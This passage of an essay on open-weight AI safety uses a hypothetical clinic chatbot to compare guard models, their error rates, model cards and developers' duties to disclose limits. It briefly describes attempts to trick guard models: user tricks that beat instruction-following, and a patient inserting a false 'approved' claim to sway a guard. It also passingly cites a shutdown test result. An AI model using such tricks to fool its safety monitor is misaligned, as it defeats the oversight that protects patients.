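| Full fine-tuning | All the original weights | Machine-learning experience and much more computing power | The deployer, by going back to a saved copy of the original |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Weights that the customer trains on the host's computers | Some programming, good examples and safety tests, but no hardware | The deployer, by going back to the original model |
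| Run-time safety policy | What a specially trained model refuses | Careful policy writing and testing | Anyone who can edit the system prompt |

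## Guard models that apply a deployer's written policy

A chatbot can break the clinic's rules no matter how carefully staff write its system prompt, and the prompt doesn't alert them when this happens. A guard model, which runs separately from the chatbot, can catch some of these failures.

### Before and after the main model

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, describe the usual arrangement. The guard takes a set of policies and some content, which is either a user's message or the message together with the model's answer. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, the policy that the content breaks. At the clinic, one exchange might go like this:

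1. A patient sends a message, and the clinic's software passes it to the guard.
2. If the guard labels the message unsafe, the software blocks it and sends a prepared reply.
3. Otherwise the chatbot writes an answer, which the software holds back.
4. The software sends the question and the answer to the guard.
5. If the guard labels the answer unsafe, the software discards it and asks the chatbot for another, which the guard also checks. Otherwise the patient sees the answer.

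The clinic has to decide what the system does after each label. If a patient mentions self-harm, the prepared reply should include a crisis line and the system should alert a nurse, because a bare refusal could make things worse. The clinic would also want to limit retries in the last step and hand the conversation to a member of staff once the limit is reached.

The guard needs to see the question along with the answer because "Yes, two is fine" may be good advice about one medicine and dangerous advice about another. For the clinic, this second check probably matters more than the first, because most patients ask harmless questions but can still get a harmful answer, for example when the chatbot draws on a corrupted web page. However, patients see nothing until the chatbot has finished its answer and the guard has checked it.

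### A fixed list of harms or a written policy

Many guards learn a fixed list of harm categories in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier learns to tell safe content from unsafe content using thousands of examples that people have labelled according to a policy, without receiving the policy itself. It can return a score for each category, as OpenAI's hosted moderation model does (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026).

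Such a classifier is fast and takes little compute to run, but it is hard to change. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a health company that wants to "allow general wellness explanations, but strictly refuse diagnostic prescriptions". A guard that has learned to flag all serious medical questions would block the explanations too, and the company would have to collect new examples and retrain it.

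Other guards take the policy as an input each time they run. The clinic could write something like this invented policy:

> Flag an answer if it tells a patient to start, stop or change the dose of a prescribed medicine. Do not flag it if it repeats general advice from the medicine's leaflet or tells the patient to ask a pharmacist. If the patient describes chest pain, flag any answer that does not give the emergency number.

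If the clinic later decides that its chatbot may explain what to do about a missed contraceptive pill, someone can add a sentence to the policy, and the guard will apply the new version from the next message on.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a research preview. It fine-tuned both sizes of gpt-oss to classify text under a policy, and released the resulting models under the same permissive licence. The deployer supplies the policy and the content. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives its conclusion. Staff can read the reasoning to see where the model misapplied a rule, then reword that rule.

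The design comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own services. OpenAI trained the tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16 per cent of its total computing for this kind of safety reasoning.

The table shows the test results in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). In the first test, each model judged content under several policies at once and scored only if it was right under every policy. The other two tests use public datasets and report F1, a score that is high only if a model catches most violations and most of its flags are correct.

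| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking (closed) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped, especially when the guards had to apply several policies at once. The smaller guard did almost as well as the larger one, so a clinic with modest hardware could use it with little loss in performance.

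The test requires a guard to judge every policy correctly, so a score of 46.3 per cent is less alarming than it looks. A guard that judged each of ten policies correctly 93 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI does not give the number of policies in the test, so a deployer cannot work out how reliable the guard is on any one of them.

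OpenAI states two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it, particularly on complex risks. Its reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. In some cases, it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the tool finds something unsafe.

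These limitations affect a clinic differently. A clinic that handles 20,000 messages a month gets about 28 an hour, so the delay for each patient would matter more than the total computing. It is also unlikely to have tens of thousands of labelled examples of its own rules being broken, so a written policy may be its only practical way to enforce a rule about prescribed doses.

The report also describes limits that a deployer could easily miss. OpenAI tested the guards in 14 languages, but only on general knowledge questions in a chat setting. It notes that this does not directly measure how well they classify content, so a clinic with Bengali-speaking patients would have to run its own tests of how well the guards classify Bengali text. The guards' reasoning can also include invented content that does not match the policy they received, so staff should check an explanation against the policy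 before acting on it.

The guards were also worse than the original models at following some instructions. When users tried to trick them into producing a phrase that the developer message ruled out, the larger guard resisted 79 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for its original model, and the smaller guard 44 per cent, compared with 66 per cent. OpenAI considers this less important because it does not recommend letting end users talk to the guards. But a guard processes text written by patients, and a patient could add a line claiming that the clinic has already approved the message. OpenAI's test does not show whether such a line would change the verdict, so the clinic should test a few examples.

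### Evidence for the trained classifier

Results from a newer guard support OpenAI's warning that trained classifiers can do better. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-weight classifier from the AI developer Reflection, trained on 14 harm categories. It takes no written policy and produces only scores. On Reflection's own test, its F1 scores were 88.8 per cent on requests and 89.0 per cent on answers. The other dedicated guards, including both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard, scored more than 10 points lower and used at least twice as much computing per item.

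The test gave Iris an advantage, because Reflection had trained it on the policy that defined the right answers, while most of its rivals saw that policy only in their prompts. On public datasets, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with their policy, the best general-purpose reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris. The results therefore support using a trained classifier when its categories match the deployer's needs, but they offer no guidance to a clinic whose main rule is about changing doses.

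Scores also let a deployer choose how high a score must be before the software acts. Ovalle and colleagues set each threshold so that the guard flagged at most 5 per cent of safe items. Iris then caught 78.6 per cent of harmful requests, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose F1 on requests was almost as high, caught only 46.6 per cent. Reasoning models tend to assign their verdicts probabilities close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

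### Other developers' guard models

The main developers' guards differ in whether a deployer can supply its own rules. *TRACE* (2026) and *Opir* (2026) describe many of them, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) covers NVIDIA's and Alibaba's in more detail. *OwlSight* (2026) tried to give the same custom rules to guards from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard had to keep its built-in list.

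| Developer | Guard model | What it looks for by default | Accepts a deployer's policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | Meta's list of harms | Yes, if the deployer overrides the list |
| Google | ShieldGemma | Sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate, harassment | Yes, as a guideline in its prompt |
| IBM | Granite Guardian | Common harms, and answers that the retrieved documents do not support | Yes, in recent versions |
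| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Alibaba's list of harms | No |
| Alibaba | YuFeng-XGuard | A built-in list of risks | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA's list of harms, in several languages | Built for NVIDIA's list |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Harms, with a fast mode for simple classification | Yes, with optional written reasoning |

IBM's check on retrieved documents could be especially useful to the clinic. If the chatbot looks up a medicine in a database and then gives a dose not listed there, a guard that checks only for hate or violence will not flag it.

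A guard model may accept a deployer's policy even if it wasn't designed to apply new ones. Li, Zeng and colleagues classify Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as guards with fixed lists, because each learned a single list in training. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers had to override Llama Guard 4's list to make it apply the rules of the social network Bluesky. Mistral's Shieldstral is designed for policies that change, but the researchers still ran it ten times on each post, once for each type of harm.

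### Whether the guard applies the policy it receives

A guard could get good results by recognising familiar kinds of harm while largely ignoring the deployer's policy. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by taking content that broke a policy and deleting the rule it broke, leaving the other rules in place. A guard that applied the edited policy should then have changed its verdict to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, did so 64 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for applying written policies, did so only 36 per cent of the time.

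DynaGuard had the highest accuracy of the three under the original policies, at 81.7 per cent, so a deployer could not have detected the problem from that score. Its accuracy fell to 74.2 per cent when the researchers shuffled the rules. A clinic can repeat both tests with its own policy in an afternoon. If the guard still flags advice about doses after staff delete the rule on doses, they can expect it to ignore some of their future changes too.

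Suleymanov and colleagues tested whether their system, CourtGuard, could adapt to a very different policy. CourtGuard searches the policy documents for relevant passages, then has one copy of a language model argue that the content is harmful and another defend it. After two rounds, a third copy gives the content 1 to 3 points for breaking the rules and 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe, and 4 as borderline.

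The researchers replaced CourtGuard's safety policy with Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, without any retraining, and gave it 100 edits to classify, half of them vandalism. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b each classified 90 per cent correctly, and the ordinary gpt-oss-20b classified 86 per cent correctly. This is good evidence that a guard can apply a policy far from the usual list of harms, but weak evidence about which system is best, because a difference of four edits could easily be chance.

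CourtGuard also needs at least five language model runs per item, and on this task it did no better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Across eight safety datasets, its average accuracy was 87 per cent, compared with 82 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 77 for Llama Guard 4. On a separate collection of attacks that people had labelled under a known policy, gpt-oss-safeguard matched CourtGuard at about 92 per cent when given a prompt based on that policy. A well-matched policy may therefore help as much as the debate.

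Accuracy figures also depend on who labelled the test. In one dataset, labellers marked as safe an answer claiming that a mixture of cinnamon and raw egg can help treat diabetes. CourtGuard flagged it as false information that could harm the public. A guard that let the answer through would have been marked correct, although no clinic would want patients to see it.

### From error rates to a clinic's workload

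Suppose that the clinic's patients send 20,000 messages a month, that 1 per cent of these messages break the clinic's policy, and that the guard catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable messages. The right-hand column shows the results if the guard wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of acceptable messages.

| | 2% wrongly flagged | 0.5% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
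| Messages that break the policy | 200 | 200 |
| Caught | 180 | 180 |
| Missed | 20 | 20 |
| Acceptable messages | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Wrongly flagged | 396 | 99 |
| All flags | 576 | 279 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 65% |

A guard that wrongly flags 2 per cent of acceptable messages is therefore wrong in more than two-thirds of its flags, because acceptable messages are so much more common than violations. Reducing that rate to 0.5 per cent more than doubles the share of flags that are correct, even if the guard catches no more violations.

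The clinic might accept either guard if a nurse reviews the flagged messages, since 576 a month is about 19 a day. If the software blocks flagged messages automatically, the first guard would block 396 acceptable messages a month, some of them from worried patients. Checking the answers as well would add false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 2 per cent of acceptable content and the errors were independent, the software would block nearly 4 per cent of acceptable exchanges.

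Published F1 scores do not give the clinic these numbers. On a test with equal numbers of acceptable and violating messages, 98 per cent of the flags from the guard in the left-hand column would be correct, and its F1 would be 94 per cent. On the clinic's own messages, the same guard's F1 would be 46 per cent, because a smaller share of them break the policy.

A developer should therefore publish the share of violations that its guard catches and the share of acceptable content that it wrongly flags, along with the policy and threshold it used. A deployer can then apply both rates to its own volume of messages. OpenAI gives neither rate for gpt-oss-safeguard, so the clinic could not fill in the table for it. *AdaGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for user-defined policies, reports the two kinds of error separately, so publishing both is feasible.

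Iris comes closer to what the clinic needs. If it caught 78.6 per cent of the 200 violations while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of acceptable messages, it would produce about 157 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only about 14 per cent of its flags would be right. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false-alarm rates on real conversations may differ from those in their test, and recommend that deployers choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

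A random sample would help the clinic estimate how often a guard wrongly flags acceptable messages, but not how often it catches violations. Among 1,000 messages, a guard with a 2 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 20 and one with a 0.5 per cent rate about 5, which is enough to tell them apart. But the sample would contain only about 10 violations, and catching 9 of those would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 60 to 98 per cent. To measure that rate more precisely, staff would have to write extra examples of violations or collect them over time.

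### A model card for a safety tool

OpenAI has since documented a different safety tool in much more detail. In November 2026, it released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, including AI-generated images. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on performance for different demographic groups, known limitations and how to interpret the share of flags that are correct in real use.

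The classifier's weights are not open, so deployers cannot run it on their own servers as they can with gpt-oss-safeguard. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI offers it free to vetted organisations through its API. This restriction is plausibly justified, because offenders with their own copy could keep altering an image until the classifier missed it. The card is still a useful example for developers of open-weight guards, because their deployers need the same information.

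In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the model card also explains why the share of correct flags can differ greatly in real traffic and discloses that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. ROOST, a nonprofit that supplies free online safety software, calls the card the first for a classifier of this kind.

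The most important result in the card is that the classifier caught about 61.3 per cent of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight this gap in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They credit OpenAI for publishing it and expect the company to investigate the cause. They also note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers publish no cards. One of them is ROOST's founding president, and ROOST worked with OpenAI on the launch, so their praise is not entirely independent, although the gap they highlight is unflattering to OpenAI.

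An average can hide a similar gap at the clinic. Suppose 170 of its 200 violating messages are in English and 30 are in Somali. A guard that catches 160 of the English messages and 20 of the Somali ones catches 90 per cent overall but misses a third of the Somali ones.

False alarms can also harm people. If the clinic let patients send photographs, a parent might send one of a toddler's nappy rash, and a mistaken flag could have serious consequences for the family. A clinic that knows how often its classifier makes such mistakes can have a trained person review each flag before anyone reports it.

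### Shared tools from ROOST

A guard model's labels are of little use unless the deployer has a system for handling them. ROOST offers Coop, a free program that organisations can run on their own servers. It has queues for reviewing flagged content, rules for automatic action, a way to handle appeals and a connection for reporting child abuse images to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI requires organisations that apply for its image classifier to have a way to review and report flagged images. ROOST describes Coop as the only free tool that supports both review and reporting.

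Coop also displays a model card by default for every outside classifier connected to it, even if the fields are empty. This puts gentle pressure on developers to document their classifiers, because users can see what is missing.

ROOST also helped develop gpt-oss-safeguard, working with OpenAI over several months to find out what deployers needed, test the model and write documentation. It then set up the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open models for safety work can share test results and advice. Few clinics could do all of the testing alone, so a clinic would benefit if another health organisation had already published a policy on doses and the guard's error rates when applying it.

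ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* describes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. But as with other open weights, flawed copies will stay in use until deployers replace them.

Coop is designed for websites where users post text and images, so the clinic would probably have to adapt it. Someone would also have to install it, connect it to the guard and read the queue. Coop has no licence fee, but the clinic would still have to pay for the nurse's time.

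### The objection that anyone can switch a guard off

Anyone who has the weights can run the main model without the guard. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges this limitation but considers external safeguards useful against accidents and against misuse by unsophisticated people.

At the clinic, only staff who control the server can switch the guard off, so a patient who wants dangerous advice can try to fool it but cannot remove it. Most of the harm the clinic has to worry about is accidental, such as a wrong answer to an honest question, and nobody involved would have a reason to disable the guard. Guardrails also made a large difference when Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro.

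The argument about unskilled misuse is weaker. A person who downloads a model with its guard already connected may not know how to disconnect it, or may not bother. But they can also look for a published version of the model that has been modified not to refuse requests, which takes little skill. A guard therefore probably deters casual misuse more than determined misuse. The Institute's ratings of such measures are its researchers' best guesses.

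The objection is much stronger when a developer uses a guard to justify publishing a dangerous model. If the weights could help someone make a biological weapon, an optional guard would do almost nothing to stop a capable attacker. A developer should leave the guard out of its worst-case assessment but still supply it to deployers.

A guard can also stop working by accident. If it crashes or responds too slowly, badly written software may let every message through without anyone noticing. The developer's sample code should withhold the chatbot's answer when the guard does not respond, and the clinic can test this by switching the guard off before any patient uses the chatbot.

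## Whether developers owe these things at all

A precise model card, a tested training recipe and a well-documented guard model would all help the clinic, but that doesn't mean the developer owes the clinic any of them. The developer gave the weights away, may not know the clinic exists, and has no agreement with it beyond a licence.

Developers might owe deployers three separate things. The first is not to mislead them, for example by publishing safety scores from a filtered service and letting readers assume that the scores describe the weights. The second is to disclose limits they could otherwise keep quiet about. The third, and most demanding, is to supply tools, such as training recipes and guard models.

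A developer can avoid misleading anyone by saying nothing about safety, so anyone defending a duty to disclose has to explain why silence would wrong the deployer. A duty to supply tools would make the developer spend time and money on other people's products. It therefore needs a further reason why the developer should do that work rather than the deployer or a third party.

The duty not to mislead needs little defence, because a false claim about a free product can hurt people as badly as one about a product they paid for. But a developer could also mislead with true statements, for example by publishing the guarded result of Concordia AI's shutdown test (12 per cent) without the unguarded one (40 per cent). In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) raise the related problem of "safetywashing", in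 which an organisation publishes information that makes it look safe without making its products much safer. A long list of passed tests could do this if the developer left out the ones its model failed.

### The argument for disclosure

The case for a duty to disclose has four premises:

1. Deployers rely on the safeguards in the weights.
2. The developer knows of limits to those safeguards, or can cheaply learn of them, that deployers cannot easily discover.
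3. Nobody can recall the weights, so deployers need the information at release.
4. Disclosure costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

The argument also depends on the moral principle that someone who hands over a product with a hidden danger should warn the recipient if doing so is easy. Most people accept this even for gifts. A man who gives his neighbour an old car should mention that the brakes are failing. The harder question is whether the four premises are true of open-weight models.

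Some deployers do not rely on the safeguards. A security firm that fine-tunes a model to write exploits wants fewer refusals, and a criminal wants none. The clinic relies on them, at least until it adds its own. Developers often encourage this reliance by advertising their safety training, and Thinking Machines says anyone can "own, run, and customize" its Inkling models. A university group that publishes an experimental model and states that it has no safety training has already given the most important warning, and invites much less reliance.

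Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* distinguishes deliberate misuse from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions. Disclosure can help only with reckless use, because it works by changing what well-meaning people do. The mistakes the clinic is likely to make are reckless use in this sense.

### Whether deployers could find the limits themselves

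Open weights let deployers run whatever tests they like, so there are some limits the developer does not need to tell them about. The clinic knows which languages its patients speak and what they ask its nurses, so it is better placed than the developer to test advice about missed doses.

The reply fails for facts about how the developer made the model. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, or on other models' judgements of which answers are better. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, and call the result "hidden heritage". A deployer then cannot tell whether a model's style of refusal came from another model, or whether the model might share the other's weaknesses. The clinic could question its chatbot for a year and still not reliably learn which data the developer had used or filtered out.

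Deployers could also miss weaknesses that they can test for but have no reason to suspect. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of a company that adapts a general model to summarise doctors' notes. The model's developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the company cannot easily identify vulnerabilities it inherits from the model.

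Leaving the testing to deployers is also wasteful. Suppose it costs $2,000 to test how well a model's refusals hold up in long conversations. If 500 deployers each run the test, they spend $1 million to learn what the developer could have found out for $2,000 and told them all. In practice, many would skip the test, especially those with the least money.

The premise includes limits that the developer can cheaply learn, because a duty covering only known limits would give developers a reason not to test. But "cheaply" is vague, and a developer could always claim that one more test would cost too much. Requiring developers to state what they have not tested reduces this problem, because a developer that skipped an obvious test would have to admit it.

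### Whether the information is needed at release

Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, which is a good reason for developers to disclose known limits at once. They can still correct the model card at any time, so the permanence of the release does not excuse them from disclosing limits that someone discovers later.

Free software projects already accept a continuing duty of this kind. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, the founder of the website software Drupal, describes how its security team keeps a privately reported vulnerability secret while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Developers of open-weight models could do the same, though retraining a model may be much harder than correcting a few lines of code.

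Because releasing weights is irreversible, developers also have a reason to learn about a model's limits before they publish. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered it to others as a service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, Z.AI could still change the model for everyone.

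### Whether disclosure costs little and prevents harm

Writing down a known result takes little work, and publishing it gives attackers fairly little help in most cases. Testing can take much more work, depending on the limit. A developer can run many refusal tests automatically, but it would have to pay doctors to judge thousands of medical answers.

Legal scholars object more generally that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues discuss this objection and reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, not ordinary consumers. This is a good answer for a software company, but less so for a clinic whose manager has never read a model card. A developer can better meet the objection by putting the few limits most likely to change a deployer's decision at the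 top of the card.

Nobody has shown how much harm such disclosures prevent. Chae and colleagues list this among their open questions and suggest comparing misuse of well-documented and poorly documented models over time. A clinic would plausibly add a guard model after reading that refusals weaken in long conversations, but this is an inference about how people would behave.

Chae and colleagues found no sign that demand from deployers leads developers of popular models to provide this information without a duty. Among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, almost all had a model card, but only about three-quarters included any safety-specific content. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much the cards covered safety and governance. The researchers measured coverage by counting keywords, which is crude because a vague disclaimer can contain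 many of them, but the result still suggests that developers' habits matter more than demand from deployers.

The argument therefore supports a duty to disclose the model's history, its serious known limits and what the developer did not test, and to correct the record later. It supports a duty to run new tests only where the developer can do so much more cheaply than deployers. It does not support a duty to test every use, and the clinic would still have to check the medical advice.

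### The argument for tools

No single set of refusals suits both a security firm and a homework app, so deployers will change the model whether or not the developer helps them. The argument for tools is that the developer should give deployers a safer way to make these changes if it can do so at lower cost than anyone else.

The first step creates no duty by itself, because a developer that offers something useful to some people does not thereby owe everyone else a version that suits them. The prediction that deployers will modify the model matters more. The developer can foresee that a clinic will fine-tune the weights and that this may weaken refusals. Help with fine-tuning could prevent this kind of accident, but so might a warning. A duty to supply tools therefore has to rest on what the developer can do that others cannot, which varies greatly between tools.

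The case that developers owe deployers documentation is strongest for the prompt format, which the developer chose and trained the model on. Documenting the format takes a few pages, and a deployer that has to guess it may lose protection it thought it had. The case is almost as strong for sharing the safety tests the developer ran before release, at least those that are harmless to publish, because the developer has already written them.

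The objection that third parties can supply the tool is much stronger for guard models. Several companies already publish guards that can check the output of any developer's chatbot. A small developer would probably build a worse one, so it would help deployers more by testing its model with an existing guard and publishing the results.

Outsiders can write training recipes, and they write many for popular models, but the developer knows more about how it trained the model and which settings might undo that training.

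Tools can also weaken safeguards, by accident or through misuse, so a developer may have good reason to withhold one. If it does supply a tool, it takes on a new duty to warn deployers about the harm the tool can do.

### Responsibility and control

Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control. A model developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A repository controls what it displays about a model's origin and which security checks it performs. Whoever builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. Users control whether they deliberately misuse the system. When something goes wrong, several of these parties may be responsible, because each had a different opportunity to prevent it.

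He compares this to drink-driving. States set alcohol limits for drivers, license bars, and in many cases hold a bar liable, as well as the driver, if it serves a visibly drunk person who then hurts someone.

The principle gives sensible results in the clinic's case. If the clinic's chatbot cancels the wrong patient's appointment, the clinic is responsible for having let it cancel appointments without approval. If the developer knew that the model often confused patients with similar names and said nothing, the developer is responsible for that omission, because it controlled the documentation.

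But control alone cannot determine what a developer owes. The clinic fully controls its server but may not know that the model's refusals are weak in Somali. Buytaert accepts that other things matter too. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control", which fits the case for disclosure better. The control principle also gives little guidance on tools, because a developer controls whether it builds a guard model, but so does every other company with the necessary skills.

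### Sharing duties along the chain

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, has tried to divide the work in more detail. In April 2024, it held a workshop with GitHub that produced a list of 15 measures. The list names the actors mainly responsible for each measure and, for some, others who should support them. The table shows six of the measures, using "modifier" in place of the list's "model adapter" and "deployer" in place of its "application developer".

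| Measure | Mainly responsible | In support |
|---|---|---|
| Test for safety and misuse | Developer | Modifier, deployer |
| Provide guidance and tools for building on the model | Developer | Modifier |
| Build durable safeguards into the model | Developer | Modifier |
| Add safety measures for a particular use | Modifier, deployer | None listed |
| Monitor misuse and user feedback | Developer, deployer | Modifier, hosting platform |
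| Provide channels for reporting incidents | Developer, hosting platform, deployer | Modifier |

Partnership on AI thus gives developers the main responsibility for documentation and tools, and cites Meta's Llama Guard as an example of such a tool. However, it writes only that developers "can" provide these things, and it presents this division of responsibility as an initial consensus among workshop participants. The consensus is good evidence of what informed people consider reasonable, but it does not show that a developer who supplies no guard model has wronged anyone.

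Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) kept the principle that several actors share responsibility. Tse and colleagues likewise conclude that modifiers, hosts and deployers each need their own safety processes, but they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for a harmful purpose. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* extends responsibility beyond AI, to banks that block suspicious payments and laboratories that control the materials for biological weapons.

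When responsibility is shared, each party may leave the work to the others. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this can happen. In their model, a developer invests in a product's safety, then a specialist company adds to that safety and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version rises in proportion to the product's final safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

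Suppose, to take simple numbers, that the companies split the revenue equally and that each one's profit is:

profit = final safety − (own contribution)²

Without rules, each company contributes 0.5 to safety, because adding more would cost it more than it earns. The table shows what happens if a regulator requires a minimum level of safety. The "specialist only" rule requires a final safety level of 0.9. The rule for both companies requires 0.6 from the developer and a final level of 1.2.

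| | No rules | Specialist only | Both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's contribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Specialist's contribution | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Final safety | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Developer's profit | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

If the rule applies only to the specialist, the developer can contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to reach 0.9. The product is then less safe than it would be without the rule, and the specialist loses most of its profit. If rules apply to both companies, neither can leave the work to the other, so the product is safer and both earn more than they would without rules.

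The effect occurs only if the rule is weak, requiring no more safety than the companies would have provided anyway. Laufer also stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model fits open weights imperfectly, because a developer that gives its AI model away gets no share of the clinic's revenue. In the model, such a developer would contribute nothing to safety whatever rules applied to the clinic. Real developers have other motives, including their reputation and the sale of related services. Still, the example weakens the claim that the developer can leave safety to the clinic because the clinic is responsible for its patients.

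### Whether disclosure is enough

A developer could describe a dangerous model honestly and still be wrong to publish it. MacCarthy makes this case in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), arguing that companies should have to reduce their models' risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. He answers the objection that others can strip out the safeguards by saying that people can remove them from closed models too, and that this possibility is a poor reason to leave them out.

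MacCarthy's answer is convincing for the clinic, which benefits from whatever safeguards the download contains and does not want to remove them. It is less convincing for weapons, because the worst users will remove the safeguards first. He therefore also wants governments to ban models that fail a safety assessment.

Özcan and colleagues hold that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Buytaert instead wants a government to have clear evidence before it blocks a release, both that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had crossed that threshold, though he expected one to do so eventually. When the evidence is unclear, as it often is, Özcan and colleagues would keep the weights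 private, while Buytaert would publish them.

The disagreement over whether developers owe these things matters less for a deployer, such as a clinic, than for people who don't use the model. A deployer that reads about a weakness can add a filter or choose another model. The victim of a biological attack could not have used the warning, so a duty to reduce that danger has to be separate from a duty to inform deployers.

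Disclosure is still necessary on the stricter view, because without it nobody else can judge whether the risks are acceptable. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss but did not present evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. The two companies may have judged their models safe, but outsiders had to rely on that judgment.

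### Free software comes as is

Free software normally comes "as is", meaning the author promises nothing about its quality and the user accepts the risk. The Apache 2.0 licence that OpenAI chose for gpt-oss contains such a clause. The custom makes sense, because far fewer people would share code for free if they had to answer for whatever strangers did with it.

A developer can use an "as is" clause to rebut a claim that it promised a model fit for medical use. The clause does not justify hiding a known danger, because users cannot knowingly accept a risk without some idea of what it is. The comparison between an open-weight model and a gift is also weaker for large developers, which may earn money from hosting or fine-tuning the models they give away.

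Small developers object, with more reason, that they could not follow rules written for large companies. Slater describes a California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages at account setup. The small teams and volunteers who maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central accounts, would have had to redesign their projects. Legislators later changed the law to spare them. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024) made a similar complaint about an earlier California bill, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down and to report extensively. Buytaert warns that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy could protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer.

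These examples concern much heavier burdens than disclosure. Any developer can write "I have not tested whether this model still refuses harmful requests" in less than a minute. The objection is therefore strong against requiring developers to run a fixed set of expensive tests or supply tools, but weak against a duty to be honest about what they have and have not done.

If a small developer is excused from running a safety test, either the clinic pays for the test or its patients bear the risk. Partnership on AI notes that small organisations can struggle to afford safety measures for a particular use, and the clinic is a small organisation too. This is a reason to scale developers' duties to their resources and to the number of people who rely on their models, rather than exempt everyone who publishes for free.

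### A hobbyist who publishes a derivative

Suppose a student fine-tunes an open-weight model on 3,000 medical questions over a weekend and uploads the result. She earns nothing from it and cannot test it properly.

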